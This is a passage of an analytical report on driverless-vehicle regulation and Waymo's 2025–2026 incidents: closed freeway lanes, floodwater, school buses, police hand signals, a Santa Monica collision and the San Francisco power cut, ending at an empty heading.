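The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027. It planned to allow small driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 under a separate permit. A taxi-like service can get this permit only if the local taxi licensing authority consents, so London, where Waymo plans to operate, can block a service in a way that Californian cities cannot.

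### The United Nations: one approval for many countries

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body that writes common vehicle rules, adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules contain common safety requirements and a shared method for checking that vehicles meet them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

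The Forum adopted two texts because countries belong to different treaties. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement whose members include Britain, Japan and the European Union countries. It works through type approval, in which a national authority checks a vehicle design before sale and other countries that apply the regulation accept the result. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some smaller vehicles.

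The other text is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement, which the United States and China have also joined. It has no system of mutual approval. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that countries may incorporate it into their own law. It therefore changes what an American robotaxi company must do only if the United States adopts it.

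Under the UN Regulation, the manufacturer defines the domain and uses a safety case to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk within it. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and correcting hazards throughout the vehicle's life. The approving authority checks both. Type approval concerns the vehicle's design, while national and local law govern whether a company may run a taxi service on particular streets. A Californian deployment permit combines more of these decisions by covering the vehicle model, the company's evidence and the places where the cars will drive.

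The UN Regulation could not take effect before late December 2026, because the 1958 agreement gives countries six months to object after they receive formal notice. The FIA, a federation of motoring clubs that also governs motor racing, welcomed both texts in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. It called them the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

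### Who should define the domain?

Developers argue that they should define the domain because they know what their sensors and software can do. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium takes this position, and California largely follows it. The company drafts the domain, and the DMV approves, refuses or later restricts it.

The industry also won several changes while the DMV was drafting the 2026 rules. The DMV had proposed requiring truck companies to submit every route and local road they intended to use, but it dropped the requirement after companies objected that the list would be a burden to maintain as they grew.

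Authorities set limits partly because they answer to the people who live along the road, including those who never chose to share it with a driverless vehicle. The California DMV therefore kept a rule that bars all heavy driverless trucks, however well they drive, from local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, unless the road is on a direct route to a depot or similar site. It justified the rule by citing the complexity of residential neighbourhoods, school zones and city centres.

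This rule shows why the dispute has no single answer. A truck's developer has the best evidence on the technical question of whether it can drive safely past a school, but also has an obvious stake in the political question of whether the public should bear the remaining risk for a shorter delivery route. An authority can reasonably remove conditions from a domain without understanding the software in detail, but it should not add conditions for which the developer never designed the system.

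Under that division, the department still depends on the developer's account of what the cars can handle, and even an honest company may be wrong about its own system. When the DMV dropped the route lists, it argued that safety cases, regular data reports and requests for information would give it enough oversight. Companies with deployment permits must regularly report their mileage and any cars stranded in traffic, among other things, but they do not have to count how often their cars leave the domain. The department can ask about an exit once it learns of one. If the car did not detect the exit, the company may not know about it either, and the first report may come from a construction worker or a police officer.

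## Closed freeway lanes and flooded streets: limits the car did not recognise

Between April and November 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least 24 times. After the first 13, Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated the software and sent them back. By October they were entering closed lanes again. In April, a Waymo car also drove into floodwater it had already detected. Closures and floods are temporary limits, and the car has to perceive them during the trip unless someone has warned the company.

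| Dates in 2026 | Closed-lane entries | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Paused freeway rides, then recalled and updated the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Narrowed the cars' permitted scope |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway rides nationwide on 11 November, the day California banned them |

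### Ramp signs in Phoenix and cones near San Francisco

Waymo opened its freeway service in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, according to CBS News. The first incidents reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the filing in which Waymo declared the defect, were in Phoenix. On 11 April 2026, and five more times on 19 April, Waymo's cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into freeway construction zones. The construction was planned in advance, so in principle Waymo could have marked the closures on its map before the cars set off.

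Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving while the company improved its handling of closures. The restrictions either did not cover the Bay Area or had ended by 18 May, when seven cars there entered lanes with active construction. The cars drove between cones that marked a closure in the adjacent lane.

In the filing, Waymo attributes the defect to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Either fault could send a car into a closed lane. Suppose a car is travelling beside a row of cones and comes up behind a slow lorry. If the software has not recognised the cones as a closure, it treats the lane beyond them as empty, and moving into it is a sensible way to avoid the lorry. If the software has recognised the closure but gives it too little weight,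 the car may still move over, because the lorry is ranked as the worse hazard. Better perception would correct only the failure to recognise the closure, while the other fault requires a change in priorities.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in a car that entered closed freeway lanes in May, told CBS News that there were construction signs and lights, and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. A car that had mistaken a closed lane for an open one would be expected to speed up, but a passenger cannot tell which of the two mistakes the software made.

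### The June recall and the return to freeways

The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. Waymo's Safety Board took up the matter on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems, all those capable of driving on freeways without a human.

Waymo estimated that 100% of these systems had the defect, meaning that all 3,871 cars had software that might take them into construction zones, not that all of them had entered one. Twelve of the 13 spring entries happened on two days. Shared software makes such clustering more likely because, if one robotaxi misreads a row of cones, the robotaxi behind it is liable to make the same mistake, whereas a second human driver may well read the cones correctly.

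Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June. According to NHTSA, the update helped the car recognise construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Separately, Waymo changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones and to let remote staff do more for a car that had entered one.

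Most of the software changes work only if the car detects the construction zone. A car that treats the lane as an ordinary one will not slow down for the construction. The work on planned zones does not depend on detection, because Waymo can use a schedule of closures to route its cars elsewhere even if they would have missed every sign. It does not protect against a closure that is missing from the schedule.

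Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and the whole driverless fleet had the new software by 29 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to July, but the June date comes from Waymo's filing. In September, Waymo extended its freeway service to Austin.

### The entries resume

According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo's second freeway recall, filed in November, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The eight presumably include the three cars that entered an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. Waymo narrowed the cars' permitted scope on 6 November, but this did not prevent the incidents on 9 November.

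On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, using its power to act immediately against an imminent hazard. The department's spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told Kelety (2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*) that the hazard was "recurring incursions" into zones where construction workers were present, and he also cited the entries of 18 May. The department said in its statement that the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions.

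The ban covers both passenger service and driverless testing. To have it lifted, Waymo must give the department evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, so promising to avoid the closures it knows about would not be enough.

Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, so the pause affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the Bay Area and Los Angeles. Some press accounts date the wider pause several days after the ban, probably because neither became public until 17 November, but a Waymo spokesperson told Kelety that the company acted on the same day as the state. Waymo continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and its service on city streets did not change.

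Waymo filed the second recall on 19 November, along with a separate one about police hand signals. The freeway recall covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The software may not properly recognise that a freeway lane is closed, so the car can enter it and keep driving. In The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo describes the circumstances as unusual and says it is still working on a remedy. The cars will stay off freeways until it has one.

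### The traffic break on Interstate 280

The other incident the DMV cited happened outside a construction zone on 6 November, while California Highway Patrol officers were conducting a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow the traffic behind them and hold it back while a hazard is cleared, in this case debris on the road.

Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* reconstructs the incident from video and the Highway Patrol's account. A Waymo car reached the line of stopped vehicles and tried to get round it. The car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and paused. Officers closed the gap, and the car moved back into the line. Rivers adds that the car had driven briefly on the shoulder. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of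 an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

A traffic break is harder to recognise than a coned-off lane. It is too brief to appear on a map and may not involve any cones or signs, because officers close the road by the way they drive their patrol cars. A driver may be right to pass a stationary police car at an ordinary breakdown, but passing one during a traffic break leads onto road that the police are trying to keep empty. Software could therefore identify every vehicle in view and still fail to recognise the closure.

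Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said that automated vehicles in general can identify all the aspects of a roadway but often cannot understand context, according to WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He also said that the data show them to be safer than human drivers. Both can be true because crashes mostly happen in everyday traffic, and traffic breaks are rare.

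The officers eventually enforced the limit by blocking the car's way. That worked on Interstate 280 because they were already there with vehicles, but construction workers behind a row of cones cannot block a car this way.

### Floodwater that the car detected

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept driving. The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

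Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because, on faster roads, the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a potentially impassable flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The sensors had therefore largely worked, and the failure was either in judging how dangerous the water was or in choosing how to respond.

The filing does not give the reason the software let the car continue, but the designers faced a trade-off. Most water on a road is shallow, and a car that stopped for all of it on a 40 mph road would often be stationary in fast traffic, where the driver behind might hit it. The designers had to set some threshold for stopping, and depth is hard to judge from the surface.

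On the day of the incident, without waiting for better software, Waymo changed what it calls the approved scope of operation, in effect its operational design domain, to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps, and every affected car had the new limits that day. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall four days later, and the company filed it on 6 May.

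These limits were meant to keep the car away from places likely to flood, at times when flooding was likely, so that it would not have to judge the water. They also stopped service on roads that stayed dry, and they still depended on somebody predicting the flood. They do not seem to have been sufficient, because in May Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas after cars had entered flooded streets, as CBS News reports.

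The new limits were only an interim remedy. Waymo was still developing the final one when it filed, and NHTSA (2026) replied that the company would have to submit an amended report describing it.

### Why a car can leave its domain without noticing

A fallback starts when the system detects a reason for it. The car has to detect the cones with its sensors, interpret them as a closure, and give the closure priority over whatever else is happening before it will stay out of a closed lane or, if it is already inside, slow down and look for a way out. If the software never interprets the cones as a closure, the fallback doesn't start, even if it would have worked well.

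Remote assistance has the same weakness. Waymo's cars contact staff when the software detects an ambiguous situation, but it detects no ambiguity when it has misclassified a closed lane as open. A second check inside the car helps only if it can detect what the first one missed, so it will also fail if it relies on the same misreading of the cones.

Waymo may not find out either, because the car's log of the trip may look normal. The company could compare its cars' routes with records of road closures, but this works only if those records exist and are accurate.

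Whether all these cases count as domain exits depends on how Waymo has defined its domain. A car that enters a construction zone has left its domain if the domain excludes such zones, but if the domain includes them on the understanding that the car will follow the cones, the car has failed to behave correctly inside it. The danger to workers is the same either way. The traffic break looks more like a failure of behaviour, because an ordinary freeway is still an ordinary freeway when the police slow the traffic.

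### Limits on the map and limits on the road

Waymo's interim response to both problems was to replace a limit that the car had to recognise with one that did not depend on its perception. For example, a route planner that excludes freeways works without detecting traffic cones, and it works equally well at night or in rain.

But a map limit is crude. The ban covers all freeway lanes, though nearly all of them are open at any given time. Philip Koopman, who welcomed the ban as firmer action than regulators had taken before, told the New York Times that losing freeways would hurt Waymo's airport business most, WPXI reports. Cars can still reach San Francisco's airport on surface streets, but the trip is less pleasant.

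Maps also go out of date. The Phoenix ramps were presumably open when Waymo mapped them, and the road in San Antonio was presumably dry. A limit marked on the map is accurate only until conditions change, and after that the car depends on its perception again. Waymo therefore cannot solve the problem by mapping more carefully.

Perception has to be extremely reliable in a large fleet. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Waymo's cars passed 100 freeway closures a day between 1 October and 6 November. They would have passed 3,700 closures over those 37 days, and eight entries would mean that they handled 99.8% of them correctly. Even at that rate, a car would end up among cones and workers about every five days.

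The most promising approach is to put temporary limits on the map quickly. Waymo's work on construction zones does this for closures that road agencies announce in advance, and California's emergency officials can now send companies the boundaries of an area to avoid. Both depend on someone reporting the change in time, so neither would have helped much on Interstate 280, where the closure moved along the road with the patrol cars.

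### Waymo's reply

Waymo makes two main points in its defence. The first is that the entries on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries. Waymo also reports none from any of the incidents in the November freeway recall.

The absence of collisions matters and may reflect some skill on the software's part, since a car that fails to recognise a closure can still detect a person or a lorry ahead and brake. But 11 incidents are too few to establish that such entries are safe. If each had an independent 24% chance of causing a collision, the probability of seeing none would still be about 5%, since 0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05. The record therefore rules out only very high risks. Cones are meant to keep traffic away from workers, so a car that has passed them has already removed a layer of protection.

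Waymo's wider safety record does not settle the matter either. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. But entering a closed lane without a collision doesn't count towards a crash rate, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways altogether. A more relevant figure would be how often human drivers enter closed lanes per million freeway miles. Some certainly do, and if they do it more often than Waymo's cars, the company would have a much stronger case, but it did not include this comparison in its statement on the ban.

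Recalls are routine. Waymo told Engadget that the two November recalls were voluntary and "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). They were voluntary only in the sense that NHTSA had not ordered them. Federal law requires a company to report a known safety defect even after fixing it (NBC Washington, *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*).

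The recall NBC Washington reported on fits Waymo's description well. Between 2022 and 2024, the company's cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with chains, gates and similar barriers that the software sometimes failed to detect. Waymo updated every affected car months before it filed the recall, so only the paperwork remained. A company that files such recalls promptly deserves some credit, and treating each one as a scandal would encourage other companies to file fewer.

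The November freeway recall concerns much the same failure as the June recall, which Waymo had reported as remedied. It came without a software fix, and Waymo was still working on one at the end of November. According to Potter, Waymo called the incidents "largely isolated". They were rare compared with the number of trips, but entries that recur after two rounds of corrections probably have a common cause.

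## School buses and police hand signals: failures inside the domain

A robotaxi can stay inside its operational design domain and still drive dangerously. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. In May 2026, one of its cars drove into a junction after a police officer had signalled it to stop. These failures happened on ordinary city streets where Waymo let its cars drive.

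### Stopping for a school bus, then passing it

CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a folding sign on the side of the bus. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and met a bus displaying both signals. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and away along its other side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) adds that students were getting off close to the car's path.

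NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The Atlanta case also led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check the cameras on its buses. None of its bus drivers had reported a problem, but the video showed Waymo's cars passing stopped buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* (2025). By 20 November the district had counted 19 cases. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to the district's letter, quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Atlanta's public schools knew of six cases.

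Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the failure to a change in how its cars predict what other road users will do. The change came in a software version that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the change, a car that had recognised a school bus and begun to yield sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way, although the law required it to stay still.

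Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company installed new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November, Topka (2025) asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, on NHTSA's behalf, whether it planned a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall eight days later, and the company filed it on 10 December.

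The filing links 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, but Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December. At least eight of Austin's citations therefore either had another cause or had not yet been traced by Waymo, so there was already reason to doubt that one correction would be enough.

### The violations after the fix

The Austin district complained that five of its 19 cases had happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* (2025). Some of those cars may not yet have had the update, which did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November, but that cannot explain the later cases. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. On 19 December, another car slowed but apparently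 did not stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026). By then the district's cameras had recorded at least 22 cases, and children were visible in seven.

A case on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend but not order changes, reconstructed it from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin and sent remote assistance a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car then passed while the bus's stop arms were still out.

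Here the car stopped correctly and sent the right query, and a person answered it incorrectly. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but a car that requests help when its software is uncertain has little basis for rejecting the reply. Changing the rule about blocking buses would not have prevented this error.

Five human drivers passed the same bus on East Oltorf Street, four of them before the Waymo car did. Waymo claims that its November update made its cars better than human drivers at this task, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). The drivers' behavior on East Oltorf Street suggests that the human standard may not be high, but one location can't establish a rate. To support its claim, Waymo cites its low number of crashes that injure pedestrians, not how often its cars stop for buses. Calculating that rate requires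 a missing figure, the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which NHTSA requested in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

The district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test, but the official who provided the buses said "another two or three violations" followed, according to an article in the records of the Oregon Legislature. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports that NTSB is also investigating a case from 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

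### The federal query and Waymo's reply

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether a recall's remedy had worked. It did so because most of the reported incidents came after the remedy date, which The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* (2026) gives as 17 November 2025.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo and NHTSA could both be right, because the cars may have kept passing buses through the winter and then improved with later software. Austin's students would then be safer, but the remedy in the December recall would have been inadequate, which is what NHTSA is trying to determine.

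The absence of citations since March is useful but limited evidence. Austin found its cases only by checking its bus cameras, so a city without such cameras might miss most violations. The summer break also reduces the number of school days in the period. But Austin does have the cameras, and it issued 20 citations between August and 1 December 2025. At that rate, it would have issued more than a dozen between March and early November 2026, and chance is very unlikely to explain why it issued none. The cars there have probably improved, provided that the district still checks its video in the same way.

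### A hand signal that the car did not remember

Waymo filed the hand-signal recall on 19 November 2026, after a collision on 8 May, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Police were directing traffic by hand at a junction when a Waymo car arrived. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong describes the incident.

1. An officer signalled the car to stop. The car recognised the signal and stopped at the line.
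2. While the car waited, crossing traffic blocked its view of the officer.
3. The crossing traffic cleared, and the way ahead looked empty.
4. The car moved off, although the officer had not signalled it to go.
5. Another vehicle came out from behind an obstruction, and the two collided.

A traffic light shows its instruction for as long as it applies. An officer's gesture may last only a second or two, but drivers must obey it until the officer gives another. A car therefore has to store the command and keep obeying it when the officer is out of sight. Waymo found that its software recognised such commands but did not reliably store them.

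Once the car had lost the command, moving off was a reasonable response to what it could see, since an empty junction is usually safe to enter. But police often direct traffic because the usual cues no longer apply. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the posted rules and follow instructions instead.

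A car that stores an officer's command to stop must also detect when the command no longer applies. If the officer leaves without waving it on, a car that keeps waiting for a signal will block the junction. A human driver would notice that the officer had gone and that other traffic was moving normally. The software needs an equivalent check, or it has to request help from remote staff.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of Waymo's report to NHTSA, appears to describe the same collision. It took place in Austin at 10:01 a.m., after an officer had directed the other car into the junction. The Waymo car slowed to yield, but the cars collided. Waymo reported no injuries, though both cars needed towing. Waymo answered "Yes" to the form's question about whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain.

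Waymo knows of no other collision caused by this fault. It began installing a correction in mid-September, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), and finished on 6 November, as The Straits Times reports. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, so much of the fleet drove with the old software for at least four months after the collision.

### Pedestrians outside crossings: Santa Monica and Tempe

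On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a queuing car and quickly crossed the road from in front of it, emerging from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone and braked before hitting her, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

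Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the car detected the girl immediately and slowed to less than 6 mph before hitting her. A car at 6 mph has about an eighth of the kinetic energy it has at 17 mph, so the braking probably spared her much worse injuries. Waymo also claims that an attentive human driver would have hit her at a significantly higher speed.

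That comparison concerns how quickly the car reacted, but NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car was cautious enough before the child appeared. It was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby.

A rough calculation shows how much the earlier speed could matter. Under steady braking over a fixed distance, the square of a car's speed falls by a fixed amount. For the Waymo car, that amount was at least

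17² − 6² = 253.

The square root of 253 is about 15.9, so a car that started braking at the same point and just as hard, but from 15 mph, would have stopped before reaching her. This calculation relies on Waymo's speeds and assumes the girl would have been in the same place. The limit was 15 mph until about 40 feet before the point of impact, and a careful driver might have kept to that speed a little longer, though the calculation does not show that 17 mph was reckless.

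NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools, whether they obey speed limits there, and what the company did after the impact. NTSB is investigating separately, and its preliminary report of March 2026 does not determine the cause. The software may not have been at fault in the collision.

An earlier death involved a much clearer failure. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. Its software made no allowance for pedestrians outside crossings. A safety driver was on board to take over, and NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the oversight of that driver and the company's safety culture among the issues the board examined. The vehicle was a prototype, so the crash is weak evidence of how well current robotaxis drive, but people do cross roads away from crossings, and the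 design should have allowed for them.

### Why a smaller domain is an expensive remedy

The car on East Oltorf Street stayed within its operational design domain. The weather was clear, the road was dry, and the speed limit was 35 mph, so the car had no domain boundary to detect and no reason to begin a fallback. It needed to keep waiting, which is part of normal driving.

Waymo could exclude stopped school buses from the domain, but this would achieve very little. The car would still have to recognise the bus, stop, and wait until it had finished loading or unloading, which is the behaviour that failed.

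A limit on times or places would work without that behaviour, but it would remove much more service. KSAT reports that the Austin district asked Waymo to stop service from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the software worked. Those hours make up about a third of the day and include both rush hours. The pause would have kept the car away from the bus on 12 January, but not from the police officer at 10:01 a.m.

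Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused. It had some grounds for refusing, since nobody had been hurt and a pause would have moved some passengers to human drivers, who also pass school buses. But the district was asking for a temporary pause in one city, and the violations in December and January showed that it was right to doubt the fix. A pause until the cars had passed a test with real buses would have been reasonable. A permanent ban at those hours would be harder to justify if the cars now stop reliably.

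It would be cheaper for school districts to share their bus routes and timetables so that Waymo could send its cars down other streets, as it does for planned construction. Cars would still meet late or diverted buses. Police have no such timetable because they often take over junctions in response to crashes or failed traffic lights.

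## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at dark traffic signals. The cars were waiting for remote staff to confirm that they could cross, and sent more requests than the staff could promptly answer. Stopping to check is a reasonable precaution for one car, but hundreds of cars did so that evening and blocked junctions, buses and an ambulance.

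### The evening of 20 December

The power cut affected 130,000 homes and businesses, and the utility was still restoring electricity two days later (Fortune, 2025). It disabled hundreds of traffic signals (eWeek, *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, 2025).

According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic signals were dark by noon, and for several hours the cars drove through those junctions without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

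Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The public broadcaster KQED, in *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), and the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

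More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to fetch the car. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic. The company has not told the city how long each stop lasted or where it happened, so the total is a poor measure of how badly the cars blocked the streets.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency management departments, identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved several cars. In seven, Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case delaying a transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency believes that staff left many other cases unrecorded because they had more urgent work,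 and it concedes that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

Fire department records include three cases in which Waymo cars hindered emergency crews.

- At 2:20 p.m., the first crew to reach the substation fire found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it so that other crews could get in.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
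- At a building fire near Grant Avenue, a Waymo car blocked a fire crew. A dispatcher was still on hold with the company 21 minutes after the city had first told robotaxi operators to avoid the area.

The substation case came more than two hours before the surge in requests, so slow answers from remote staff probably do not explain it.

Waymo's telephone line for emergency crews became overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the city's emergency operators were handling about 40% more calls than on an average day. City officials failed to reach Waymo until Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned the company himself, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*.

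Reports of blocked streets peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Suspending rides stops new trips but leaves the cars on the street, and a car returning to its depot may have to cross more junctions without working traffic lights. Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back in waves.

### Why the cars waited

Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop and take turns crossing. Waymo designed its cars to do the same, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, though, a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it should proceed, and waits for their answer. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment as a precaution and kept them as the fleet grew.

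The checks make sense for a single car. A signal may look dark because the power is off, or because the car has failed to see a red light. Crossing on red could kill someone, while waiting 20 seconds for confirmation delays the trip only slightly.

Mobile networks also failed during the power cut, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility that cars lost contact with staff. Waymo mentions only the backlog in its explanation. The cause matters because Waymo designed its cars to pull over when they lose their connection, whereas a connected car that gets no answer stays where it is, which may be in front of a junction.

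### How a queue forms

A backlog of requests can build quickly. A hypothetical robotaxi company has 20 remote staff on duty. To keep up, it needs a number of staff equal to the requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each request takes.

| Situation | Requests per minute | Minutes per request | Staff needed | Staff on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 12 | 1 | 12 | 20 |
| Power cut | 30 | 1 | 30 | 20 |
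| Power cut, harder questions | 30 | 1.5 | 45 | 20 |
| Power cut, half the requests avoided | 15 | 1 | 15 | 20 |

On an ordinary evening, eight staff members are free on average, and nearly every car gets an answer at once. During the power cut, 30 requests arrive each minute and staff can answer only 20, so the queue grows by ten cars a minute. If this continued, about 100 cars would be waiting after ten minutes, and the newest would wait five minutes for an answer. After half an hour, there would be 300 cars in the queue, and the newest would wait 15 minutes.

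The queue would eventually stop growing, because a waiting car doesn't reach any more dark signals. If the company had 600 cars in the area and each sent a request after every 20 minutes of driving, requests would start at 30 a minute and fall as more cars stopped. They would settle at 20 a minute, with 400 cars driving and 200 waiting about ten minutes each time. A third of the fleet would then be blocking the road, even with all the staff working without a break.

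Hiring ten more people would prevent this, but 18 of the 30 would then be idle on an ordinary evening. At a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors in March 2026, one supervisor objected that some of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines. According to KQED, Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, replied that their location had made no difference. He was probably right, since the distance adds only a tenth of a second to a wait of minutes.

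The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean freeing particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. Staff who answer requests in the order they come in may advise a car in the middle of a line while the one at the front is still waiting.

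Koopman says in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* that developers often program automated cars to stop and request help when uncertain, which becomes a problem when thousands do it at once. Reaching a minimal risk condition does not solve this problem, because the condition is meant to reduce the risk of a crash, and a stopped car can delay an ambulance without crashing.

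### What Waymo changed

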